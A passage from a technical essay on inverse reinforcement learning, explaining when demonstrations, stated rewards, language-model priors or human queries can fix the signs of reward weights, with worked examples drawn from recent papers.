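With advice and traces, the person has to notice what the robot doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot identifies these gaps itself. Each feature has its own rationality parameter, β_i. If the arm passes a laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping a coffee cup upright to think about it, and both explanations fit the motion equally well.

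The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it. It then names the feature that people most probably neglected, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. The robot uses the variation only to choose which feature to ask about. It learns the sign from the new demonstrations, for which it assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others. Since Merker and colleagues allow no negative β_i, a person who pursues a feature in the wrong direction, like the driver who thinks tailgating prevents collisions, would still mislead the robot.

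Twelve people tried three versions of the request on a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The gain is small, and it includes the effect of the special weighting, which is only justified when the robot has told people what to focus on. The robot also named the right feature every time, because the researchers had chosen it.

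The robot can also choose where a demonstration should start. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small grid that contains mud, water and lava, whose rewards the learner doesn't know. For every square, the learner calculates how much it expects to learn from a demonstration starting there, and it asks the expert to start at the square with the highest value. The learner therefore gets demonstrations from places the expert would never have reached by himself.

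How the learner measures information affects which states it asks about. Under one earlier rule, it asks about the states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. The grid also has a jail that nobody can leave, where all actions are equally good and the expert therefore chooses at random. These choices remain unpredictable however many the learner sees, so under this rule it can keep asking about the jail forever.

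Bajgar and colleagues offer two replacements. The first gathers information about the reward itself, which suits a researcher who wants to know the signs for their own sake. The second gathers information about where the learner's policy may be making serious mistakes, and stops gathering information about a reward once the best action is clear. For the second rule, they prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the policy is, with high probability, nearly optimal. They describe it as the first such guarantee for an expert who makes errors. The bound assumes that β, and therefore the expert's basic competence, is known.

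### Signs from a language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like and avoid, and querying one costs almost nothing. In recent work, though, they more often supply judgements of relevance than signs. Merker and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to discard features that a typical person would not care about. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) converts a model's judgements of which variables matter into a prior for statistical regression. When the model estimated the probabilities of relevance directly, methods that used no language model consistently did better. The proposed prior therefore takes only the relative weights from the model and sets the overall number of relevant variables separately.

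The closest thing to a soft sign prior also comes from regression. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) give a language model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on stroke is" and read off the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The score is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "positive" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. They repeat this with different phrasings, then give the variable's coefficient a Gaussian prior with the same mean and standard deviation as the scores.

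This implies a value of q. If the scores average 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% share for "positive", and their standard deviation is 1, the prior probability of a positive coefficient is about 0.92. If the standard deviation is only 0.3, the probability is 0.999998, and the learner would need evidence of about 500,000 to 1 to doubt the sign. The standard deviation measures how consistently the model answers, not how often it is right, so a consistent mistake becomes almost a hard constraint. The word "positive" can cause such mistakes because it can mean either that a variable increases the outcome or that its effect is welcome. For example, smoking has a positive effect on the risk of stroke only in the first sense.

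Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets, training on deliberately unrepresentative samples. The method improved predictions on 13 and recovered an average of 42% of the accuracy lost to the poor sampling. The priors must therefore contain useful information, but the improvement in predictions does not measure how many signs were correct.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model two questions about a robot arm carrying coffee. For the first, the model lists which quantities in the robot's surroundings are relevant to an instruction and which are not, without giving them signs. The second is used when the instruction is incomplete. Given "Table", a demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points, the model must decide whether the person wanted the arm close to the table or away from it. This is a choice of sign, but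 the model makes it by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, not from general knowledge alone.

GPT-5 recovered the full instruction 76.4% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often it got the sign right. The test also included commands such as "Stay away", which state the direction but leave out the object, and an answer counted as correct if any of the model's suggestions matched. If the two kinds of command were equally common, the model's accuracy on missing directions could have been anywhere from about 53%, hardly better than guessing, to 100%. Sapora and colleagues use a language model to write the whole reward as code, including the signs, but they too evaluate the reward as a whole. How often a language model gets a feature's sign right is therefore still unknown, but it would be fairly easy to test.

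Hwang and colleagues provide good evidence about how to use such a source. They compared two ways of applying the language model's judgements of relevance. The hard version deleted every quantity the model labelled irrelevant. The soft version kept those quantities but penalised the learned reward for depending on them. With perfect judgements, both versions beat a method that used the instruction without any judgement of relevance. With the language model's real judgements, the soft version kept its advantage, but the hard version did poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated, because it had deleted information that more data could not restore. A false sign imposed as certain would fail in the same way, although nobody in this work has run that comparison for signs.

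### Acting when a sign stays unknown

Some features will be missing from all of these sources because nobody thought of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot that should reach its target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test environments contain no lava, so she never considers it. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives straight through because its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

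Their remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their true standards, in the environments they had in mind. If w̃ is the reward she wrote and φ̃ lists the feature totals that a robot would collect with it in her test environment, then the probability that she writes w̃ when her true weights are w is

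P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where β now measures how good she is at designing rewards. The lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes, so the weight on lava drops out, and the robot's beliefs about it remain exactly what they were before. The weight on grass doesn't drop out, because Alice saw what the robot did around grass. A declared sign thus counts for a lot in the conditions its author considered, and for nothing outside them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot must know for this to work. It needs the reward she wrote, the alternatives she could have written, and how an agent would behave under each.

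Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that running ordinary IRL on imaginary data is a good approximation. The robot works out how it would behave in the test environment under Alice's reward, and treats that behaviour as β demonstrations from an expert. Declared and demonstrated preferences then enter the same calculation, with a larger β for a designer who deserves more trust.

The robot is left with many possible rewards, some that penalise lava and some that favour it. Averaging them would bring back the original mistake. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a shortcut takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a lava-free detour takes 8. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, its average is zero, so the shortcut has an expected value of −4 and the detour −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of rewards and choose the path whose worst value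 across the sample is highest. The shortcut's worst value is −14 and the detour's is −8, so the robot takes the detour.

A worst case must be measured against a baseline. If one option is assigned the value zero, the cautious robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under every reward in the sample, and a different choice of zero reverses the decision. Syed and Schapire's game uses the expert's performance as the baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting state, which makes it stay put when in doubt, and the feature totals from Alice's test environment, which make it fall back on familiar behaviour. The second worked best in their trials, where the test and deployment environments were much alike. It has the same effect as leaving a feature's sign open in Syed and Schapire's game, where the learner copies the behaviour it knows on that feature.

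In simulated grids with 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava feature and received only 50 numerical readings from each square. The problem became much harder when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The objection to this caution is that an unfamiliar thing may be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". Planning for the worst reward in a sample makes this problem unnecessarily severe because it discards the probabilities that a soft prior was meant to preserve. If the robot is 99% sure that a feature is good and draws 100 possible rewards, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them makes the feature bad, and one is enough to keep the robot away.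 Drawing more rewards makes the robot more likely to avoid the feature, even without new evidence. Caution can be defined in other ways. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sample, and a robot could also plan against the worst 5% of rewards instead of the single worst.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves reply that the robot should ask. Suppose the pot is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, and leaving it alone is worth zero. If the robot asks first, it will take the pot half the time and leave it otherwise, for an average reward of 5, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 5. But a robot that considers only the worst case would never ask, because after the worst answer it would leave the pot alone anyway and have only the lost reward from asking. The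 robot therefore needs probabilities to decide whether to ask, even if it is cautious about everything else.

The robot also needs a way to ask the question. Merker and colleagues' robot can ask about the laptop because somebody has already given it a feature for distance to the laptop. A robot that knows lava only as 50 unusual readings can avoid it but has no name for it, so it would have to show Alice the place and ask whether she minds.

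## When demonstrations determine a sign and when they leave it open

Even if the designer accepts that the expert is rational, which rules out the perverse planners described earlier, the features and the environment can prevent demonstrations from determining a sign. For example, if every policy that changes a driver's speed also changes his collisions in proportion, no amount of recorded driving can show which of the two he likes. The designer can often work out which signs a set of demonstrations could determine, and therefore which ones are worth declaring.

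### The weights that make an expert optimal

An expert is optimal under the weights w if no other policy has a higher value, which means that

w·(μE − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

Each inequality compares the expert's behavior with an alternative the expert could have chosen. The weight vectors w that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, because any positive multiple of such a w also satisfies them.

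We can find the reward weights that make the expert's policy optimal without listing every policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates a theorem of Ng and Russell's that needs only one inequality for each state and each action the expert didn't choose there. Each inequality requires that taking that action once and then returning to the expert's policy doesn't increase the value. With 100 states and four actions, there are 300 inequalities, all linear in the weights.

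To test the sign of feature k, we find the smallest and largest values of w_k in the cone, keeping the length of w at most 1 so that both values are finite. If the smallest value is 0 and the largest is positive, no negative weight fits the behaviour. If the smallest is negative and the largest is positive, both signs fit. The smallest value is never above 0, because a reward of zero makes every policy optimal. The test can therefore rule out the wrong sign, but it can't show that the feature matters to the expert.

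The table applies the test to four invented cases. The last two use the careful, hurried and aimless policies from earlier.

| Expert (speed, collisions) | Alternatives | Possible speed weights | Possible collision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) and (2, 2) | −0.71 to 0.71 | −0.71 to 0.71 |
| Hurried (10, 1) | Careful (6, 0), aimless (5, 6) | 0 to 1 | −0.97 to 0.71 |
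| Careful (6, 0) | Hurried (10, 1), aimless (5, 6) | −0.99 to 0.24 | −1 to 0 |

In the first case, each alternative differs from the expert's behavior in only one feature. The expert could have gone slower with the same number of collisions, or had one more collision at the same speed. Subtracting each alternative's (speed, collisions) from the expert's gives (1, 0) and (0, −1), so the speed weight can't be negative and the collision weight can't be positive.

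In the second case, the differences are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the weights must add up to zero. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both fit. A driver who likes speed exactly as much as he dislikes collisions is indifferent between the three policies, and so is a driver with the opposite tastes. The demonstration shows that any non-zero weights have opposite signs, but not which is positive. If the designer declares that collisions are bad, which adds the inequality w₂ ≤ 0, the speed weight cannot be negative.

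The hurried driver's speed weight can't be negative either, but his collision weight may have either sign. He may dislike a collision up to four times as much as he likes a unit of speed, since he would have had to give up four units of speed to avoid one collision by driving carefully. He may also like collisions, but no more than speed, because driving aimlessly would have meant five more collisions and five fewer units of speed. The careful driver can't like collisions, but he may like or dislike speed.

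Sometimes only zero weights satisfy all the inequalities. The expert is then not optimal under any nonzero weighting of these features, so either the feature list is incomplete or the expert makes mistakes.

### Features that move together

Most experts are inconsistent, and maximum entropy IRL uses that inconsistency to estimate one set of weights instead of a whole cone. Let μ0 be the average feature totals under undirected behaviour, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies between undirected paths and how far the features vary together. Small weights w shift the model's average totals from μ0 to about μ0 + Σw. The fitted model must match the expert's totals, so

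w ≈ Σ⁻¹(μE − μ0).

When features are correlated, a weight may not have the same sign as the expert's difference from undirected behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that faster undirected drives also have more collisions, and that the expert exceeds undirected driving by 0.10 standard deviations on speed and 0.05 on collisions. The formula then gives quite different weights depending on how strong the correlation is.

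| Correlation | Speed weight | Collision weight | Trajectories needed to determine the sign of a weight of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | −0.21 | 526 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the expert has more collisions than an undirected driver even though he dislikes them. A driver who cared only about speed, and exceeded the undirected average speed by 0.10, would have 0.09 more collisions as a side effect. The expert has only 0.05 more, so he must be avoiding some.

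In the last column, a sign counts as determined when the true weight is two standard errors from zero, which leaves about a 2% chance of estimating the wrong sign. With n trajectories and a correlation of ρ between the two features, the standard error is about 1/√(n(1 − ρ²)), so determining the sign of a weight w takes about 4/(w²(1 − ρ²)) trajectories. A weight of 0.02 would take a hundred times as many as a weight of 0.2. With more than two features, ρ² becomes the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. If they predict 99% of it, a weight of 0.2 takes about 10,000 trajectories.

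Declaring one sign helps more when the features are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the demonstrations determine the sum of the two weights about 4.4 times as precisely as their difference. In the example the sum is about 0.08, so if the designer declares that collisions are bad, the speed weight must be at least about 0.08, apart from sampling error. This is a milder version of the second case in the previous table, where the sum was exactly zero.

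Leaving out a correlated feature is worse than having too few trajectories, because collecting more data can then make an analyst more confident in the wrong sign. An analyst who recorded only collisions would compare the expert with undirected driving, estimate a weight of +0.05, and conclude that the expert likes hitting cars. After 1,600 trajectories, that estimate would be two standard errors above zero.

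### Checking whether a recording is informative

Engineers who study robot and human movement call the same problem inverse optimal control and usually work with costs instead of rewards. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) gives a test for whether part of a recorded movement contains enough information to recover the weights.

If a movement is optimal, very small changes to it barely affect its total cost. Jin and colleagues use this to write linear equations in the r unknown weights and n further unknowns, where n is the number of variables in the system's state. The further unknowns represent whatever happens after the recording stops. When the number of independent equations, called the rank, reaches r + n − 1, all the solutions lie on a single line, so the data determine the weights up to a multiple. If the system meets a technical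 condition, further observations never lower the rank. If the rank reaches r + n, no non-zero weights fit, which suggests that the list of features is incomplete.

In a simulation of a two-jointed robot arm with two relevant features, the method needed an average of about 101 of the 2,000 time steps to recover the weights. With four irrelevant features added, it needed about 414. The average error in the weights stayed below 0.4% in both cases. Extra candidate features therefore need not make the recovered weights inaccurate, but they require more data.

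The multiple can be negative. Small changes to a movement have almost no effect on its cost when that cost is at its highest or lowest, so both extremes satisfy the same equations. The rank test therefore determines the signs of the weights relative to each other but not the overall sign. Jin and colleagues' algorithm requires the weights to add up to one, which gives the correct overall sign only if the true weights have a positive sum. If the true weights were (0.6, −0.8), it would return (−3, 4), with both signs reversed.

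Without a check of this kind, an uninformative recording can produce a wrong sign even when the expert is optimal. In another simulation, the true weights were 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169. The system came almost to rest within about ten steps, so later steps contained little information. When the recording began at the sixth step or later, older methods that ignored what happened after the recording ended estimated the weights as 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924, making the largest true weight negative. Their estimates recovered only when the recording ran to the end of the movement.

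Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024), in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*, studied which movements contain enough information for two existing methods to recover the cost weights, assuming that one weight is already known. Both methods fail when a system with two state variables returns to rest without oscillating, along a path on which the variables shrink at the same rate. The costs depend on the squares of the state variables and of the control, so they all shrink in proportion, and their relative weights can't be determined from the recording. When the system oscillates on its way to rest, the proportions keep changing. One method then recovered the true weights in simulations, while the other still failed under some conditions.

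### Changes to the reward that behaviour can't reveal

Some signs remain open even if the designer observes the expert's policy perfectly. Suppose some combination of features, v, has the same total v·μ(π) under every policy. Adding a multiple of v to the weights then changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the expert behaves as before. If v includes feature k, a large enough multiple can give w_k either sign.

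The simplest combination of this kind is a single feature that never varies, such as leaving the road when there is a wall on both sides. The sign test then returns a range from −1 to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour reveals nothing about the reward in states the agent can't reach. It also can't reveal the reward of a state the agent leaves at the start and never enters again.

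The combination may also involve features that do vary. For example, a driving task might have one feature each for the left, middle and right lanes, with exactly one of them equal to 1 at any time. Their sum is always 1, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same driving as −3, −2 and −1. The sign of the left lane's weight is therefore arbitrary, but demonstrations can still show whether the left lane is better than the middle one. The designer can make the signs meaningful by removing one lane's feature, so that each remaining weight compares its lane with the removed one.

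*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an example of the same ambiguity, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Amin and Singh regard adding a constant to every state's reward as a change of representation, like switching between dollars and cents. They are right for predicting behaviour, but adding a constant, unlike changing units, can make a positive weight negative.

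In other cases the cancellation happens over time. Suppose a delivery robot has to alternate between loading and driving. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 9 for loading and a penalty of 10 for the next driving step cancel out, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An observer can't tell whether the robot receives both or neither. Cao and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever an environment forces the agent to cycle through groups of states in a fixed order.

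The most general version is potential shaping. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can choose any potential Φ, a function of the state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′ without changing the optimal policies. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign, so only the starting state's potential survives in the total.

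Shaping can reverse the sign of a reward. Suppose a driver receives −2 for entering a tunnel and no other reward. Let Φ be 10 inside the tunnel and 0 outside, with γ = 0.9. Shaping then adds 9 on entering, −1 for each further step inside and −10 on leaving, so the reward for entering changes from −2 to +7.

| Event | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the tunnel | −2 | +7 |
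| Staying inside for another step | 0 | −1 |
| Leaving the tunnel | 0 | −10 |

A driver who enters and leaves on the next step gets 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2 under the second reward, the same as under the first. Both rewards lead to identical driving, but entering the tunnel has a negative weight in the first and a positive weight in the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* counts such changes as harmless. This is true for an agent that keeps the whole reward and the same discount factor, but someone who wants to read off the signs would get a different answer from each reward.

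The ambiguity exists only if the listed features can express a potential. If the designer lists entering the tunnel but not staying inside or leaving, the features cannot express one, and the driver's choices can determine the sign. A short list therefore leaves fewer signs open. But if leaving the tunnel matters to the driver, a designer using the short list attributes the effect of leaving to entering, much as the analyst who recorded only collisions attributed the effect of speed to collisions.

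With a separate reward for every action in every state, a great deal remains open. Cao and colleagues prove that if a noisy expert follows the policy π, then for any function v of the state, exactly one reward has v as its value function and explains the policy:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here λ measures how noisy the expert is, and the last term averages over the states that the action may lead to. With 100 states and four actions, the observer has 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four action probabilities in each state add up to one. The other 100 are the values v(s), which the observer can choose freely.

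Some comparisons survive this freedom. If two actions a and b in the same state have the same consequences, the terms with v cancel, leaving

f(s, a) − f(s, b) = λ ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

If sounding the horn has no effect on what happens next, a driver who sounds it 30% of the time dislikes doing so, whatever v is. The sign was easy to infer in the earlier choice between two options that differed in only one feature because that choice had no effect on what happened next either. But most driving decisions change what can happen later, so an observer who sees a driver brake may not know whether he likes braking or wants to avoid what would otherwise come next.

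### Watching the expert in several environments

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work inferred the reward from behaviour in one fixed environment. A second environment can separate rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the first. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that takes the shortest path to a square x from anywhere in a maze. Either x is the only square with a positive reward, or another square, y, could have a smaller positive reward, in which case the agent would pass through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x did. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding. In a third maze, the agent goes to y if y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

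They prove that an experimenter who can choose every transition probability needs very few environments. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the chosen states for the next round. With 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and another seven find the worst. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Seven rounds of adjusting α place every state to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

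This scale gives the signs of ordinary features. If two states differ only in that a collision occurs in one of them, the position of the collision state minus that of the other has the same sign as the collision weight. But the scale has no natural zero, so it doesn't show whether a state is good or bad in itself. All of this assumes that the agent is rational.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the inferred reward was off by more than 5 on at least one square, even for the best of over a thousand combinations of maze and algorithm setting. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more experiments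 than the best possible strategy.

Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for noisy experts. If two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The tunnel example shows why a different discount factor helps. With γ = 0.5, a driver with the original reward still gets −2 for a quick trip through the tunnel and avoids it, but a driver with the shaped reward gets 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 2 and seeks it out.

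Changing the roads wouldn't tell these two drivers apart if γ stayed at 0.9. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities when rewards depend on moves between states, as they do for entering and leaving a tunnel. Cao and colleagues' result about different environments concerns rewards that depend only on the state and action, not on where the action leads. A designer who plans to use several environments therefore needs to know which kind of feature he has.

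The environments must also differ enough for the reward to be estimated accurately. With 100 states and four actions, the two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknown values. But if the environments are nearly alike, many of the equations almost repeat each other, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues say this is often the main practical concern.

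Even one environment can be enough if the agent has a deadline. Cao and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues (2021) with showing this for environments without chance and extend the result to environments with chance. They assume that the reward function is the same at every step, that the agent stops at a known time, and that its actions can take it through the states in sufficiently varied ways. With one step left, the agent considers only the immediate reward and any final reward, which the observer already knows, so its choices reveal the immediate rewards. With more time left, it also considers later rewards. Comparing its choices in the same state at different times therefore separates immediate from later rewards, just as comparing a patient agent with an impatient one does. The observer needs many complete episodes to make this comparison.

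These theorems are easier to apply to laboratory experiments than to existing recordings. A psychologist can rebuild a maze for a mouse, but a company with recordings of ordinary driving can't change how the drivers discount the future. The theorems also assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes, which wasn't true of the worms described earlier, whose preference itself changed with their food supply.

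### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Without further data, an algorithm must choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and its rule for choosing can determine the signs. Amin and Singh describe a standard rule, based on Ng and Russell's work, that favours rewards that make the expert's actions much better than the alternatives and penalises the total size of the rewards. Suppose that an agent on a 25-square grid always walks to square B. This could be explained by a reward of +1 at B and zero elsewhere, or by a reward of −1 on each of the other 24 squares and zero at B. The two differ only by a constant, so they make the expert's actions better by the same margin. The penalty is 24 times as large for the second, so the rule selects the first, which implies that the agent likes B and not that it dislikes everywhere else. This may be a sensible conclusion, but the sign comes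 from the rule, because the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well.

Shehab and colleagues study agents whose rewards change over time, so even more rewards could explain the same behaviour. They consider two kinds of prior knowledge. The first is that the reward rarely changes. In this case, their algorithm works backwards from the final step, using a single reward to explain as long a stretch of behaviour as possible before allowing a change. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. The second is that every reward is a weighted sum of a few features that the algorithm has to discover.

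Their first experiment shows how much data it can take to infer an unrestricted reward. The agent moved around a 25-square grid for 50 steps, and its reward changed five times. With 8,000,000 trajectories, the algorithm found all five changes in every trial. With 200,000, it found only about one. It needed far more than the few hundred trajectories in the earlier example because it had to estimate separate probabilities for five actions in each square at each step. A designer who can supply a short list of features needs far less data, if the list is right.

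Assuming there are few features doesn't determine their signs, since flipping the signs of both a discovered feature and its weight leaves the reward and the number of features unchanged. In the second experiment, the true features marked a home square and a water square. Shehab and colleagues aligned the discovered features with the true ones before comparing the weights, and that alignment fixed which direction of each feature counted as positive. On a real problem, someone would have to examine each discovered feature and decide what having more of it means.

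## Whether the demonstrations are good enough to learn signs from

Informative demonstrations can still lead to the wrong sign if the expert is consistently bad at the task. Occasional accidents only make a driver's dislike of collisions look weaker than it is. But a driver who makes the same mistake on every trip, like the one who thought tailgating prevents collisions, may crash more often than an undirected driver. An algorithm that is free to choose the signs will then usually infer a positive reward for collisions.

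When the recordings come from many people, the inferred sign can depend on the mix of good and bad drivers. Suppose that undirected driving causes 2 collisions per trip, good drivers cause none and bad drivers cause 8. If less than a quarter of the recordings come from bad drivers, the average is below 2, and a learner that looks only at collisions infers that collisions are bad. If more than a quarter do, it infers that collisions are good, even if most of the drivers never had one.

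Declared signs prevent this by making the learner treat extra collisions as mistakes, as Syed and Schapire's learner did with the driver who tried to crash. But their learner compares itself with the average demonstration, and bad drivers make that average easier to beat. If a quarter of the recordings come from bad drivers, a learner with 1.5 collisions per trip beats the average while driving worse than three quarters of the people it learned from.

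### Beating each demonstration separately

Ziebart, who also led the work on maximum entropy IRL, later proposed a stricter standard. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, look for behaviour that is at least as good as every demonstration on every feature. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the designer defines each feature so that less of it is better, and no weight can be negative. Let f_k(ξ) be the total of feature k in the learner's trajectory ξ, and f_k(ξ̃) its total in a demonstration ξ̃. If f_k(ξ) ≤ f_k(ξ̃) for every feature, we can multiply each inequality by a weight w_k ≥ 0 and add them up:

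Σ w_k f_k(ξ) ≤ Σ w_k f_k(ξ̃).

The learner's trajectory then has no higher cost than the demonstration, whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues call this Pareto dominance. Their definition allows ties on every feature, unlike the one used earlier.

This guarantee holds even if the demonstrators had different weights, but beating their average does not give the same protection. Suppose one driver has 2 collisions and arrives 8 minutes late, while another has 8 collisions and arrives 2 minutes late. A learner that has 4 collisions and arrives 4 minutes late beats their average of 5 collisions and 5 minutes. But if the first driver cares only about collisions, the learner has done worse than that driver by the driver's own standards. To be sure of satisfying both drivers, the learner would need to have at most 2 collisions and arrive at most 2 minutes late.

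Often no trajectory can do that well, so Ziebart and colleagues minimise the shortfall, which they call subdominance. For one feature and one demonstration it is

[α(f(ξ) − f(ξ̃)) + β]₊,

where [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. They set β to 1, so the loss falls to zero once the learner beats the demonstration by a margin of 1/α. This is a hinge loss, a flat line joined to a sloping one, as in the classification method known as the support vector machine. The table shows the loss for a learner with 4 collisions when α = 0.5, which makes the margin 2.

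| Collisions in the demonstration | Learner's lead | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 |

The demonstration with 20 collisions has no influence, and it would still have none with 200, even though the average number of collisions would rise from about 9 to about 69. Poor demonstrations lose their influence because the learner easily outperforms them, so nobody has to identify them first. The demonstrations that still have influence are called support vectors.

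Recording errors that make a demonstration look worse than it was are mostly harmless, but those that make it look better do more damage because the learner will keep trying to beat a result the demonstrator never achieved.

In each training iteration, the algorithm computes the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights, then finds the demonstrations that this trajectory fails to beat by the full margin. For each feature, it adjusts α and raises the weight according to the number of such demonstrations. The update is multiplicative, so a weight never changes sign.

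The number of support vectors also indicates how well the result carries over to new people. If the loss counts only the worst feature of each demonstration, the expected share of new demonstrations that the learner dominates is at least the share of training demonstrations that are not support vectors. With 20 demonstrations and 4 support vectors, this bound is 80%. If the loss adds up all the features, the same bound holds for each feature separately.

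### Moving a cursor to a target

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people, who each moved a computer cursor to a circular target 300 times. The six features were the cursor's squared position, speed and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and at right angles to it, then added up over the movement. The researchers trained on 200 of the tasks and tested on the other 100.

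The learner's movements dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, meaning that they were at least as good on all six features. Maximum entropy IRL's movements dominated 50%, because the slowest and clumsiest recordings had distorted the weights it learned. It was not copying people's wobbles, since the researchers had it carry out the best movement for those weights. When they removed the longest recordings from the training data, its score rose to 72% at most.

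Removing training recordings lowered the score of subdominance minimisation, because some of them were useful support vectors. Once at least 70% were removed, maximum entropy IRL did better on the full test set. On a test set cleaned in the same way, subdominance minimisation did better however many training recordings were removed.

Despite these results, its weights may not describe what people wanted. A straight movement has no sideways motion, so it beats every demonstration on the sideways features as soon as their weights are above zero, and the algorithm doesn't need to adjust them further. Like MWAL, it is designed to find a good policy, not to estimate the expert's reward.

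### What the signs add and what the loss adds

The method differs from maximum entropy IRL both in its declared signs and in its loss. To separate the two, we can add the negation of every feature, as Syed and Schapire did to remove their declared signs. Ignoring the margin, the losses on a feature and its negation add up to

α[f(ξ) − f(ξ̃)]₊ + α[f(ξ̃) − f(ξ)]₊ = α|f(ξ) − f(ξ̃)|.

Without the signs, the learner incurs a penalty for any difference from a demonstration, even an improvement. The total penalty over all the demonstrations is smallest when the learner matches their median. The next table shows what the learner must do under each combination when the demonstrations have 3, 5 and 20 collisions.

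| | Compare with the average | Compare with each demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Signs open | Match 9.3 collisions | Match 5 collisions |
| Signs declared | Have at most 9.3 | Have fewer than 3, if possible |

The loss protects the learner from extreme demonstrations even when the signs are not assumed, but only assumed signs let it outperform the typical demonstrator by design. If most demonstrators are bad, the median is bad too, and a learner without assumed signs has no way to correct for this.

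The cursor study compared only two of the four combinations, so it does not show how much each part contributed to the 28-point gain. It does suggest that wrong signs were not the problem. Ziebart and colleagues plotted both sets of learned weights on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show negative numbers, so maximum entropy IRL apparently found positive costs too. If so, its mistakes were in the relative sizes of the weights. Data cleaning recovered 22 of the 28 points, which suggests that poor recordings affected the results.

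But the cleaning also relied on a declared sign. Removing the longest recordings assumes that slow movements are bad, and Ziebart and colleagues warn that such a simple guide to quality is rarely available for more complex tasks. The 78% figure also depends on declared signs, because someone has to decide which direction is better on each feature before counting the demonstrations that the learner dominates.

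### From cursors to decisions about people

*Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applies the same loss to decisions about people. The two tasks are to predict from census data whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year and to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The features are the error rate and three measures of unequal treatment between groups. For each group, these measures compare how often decisions are positive, how often they are wrong, and how reliable they are.

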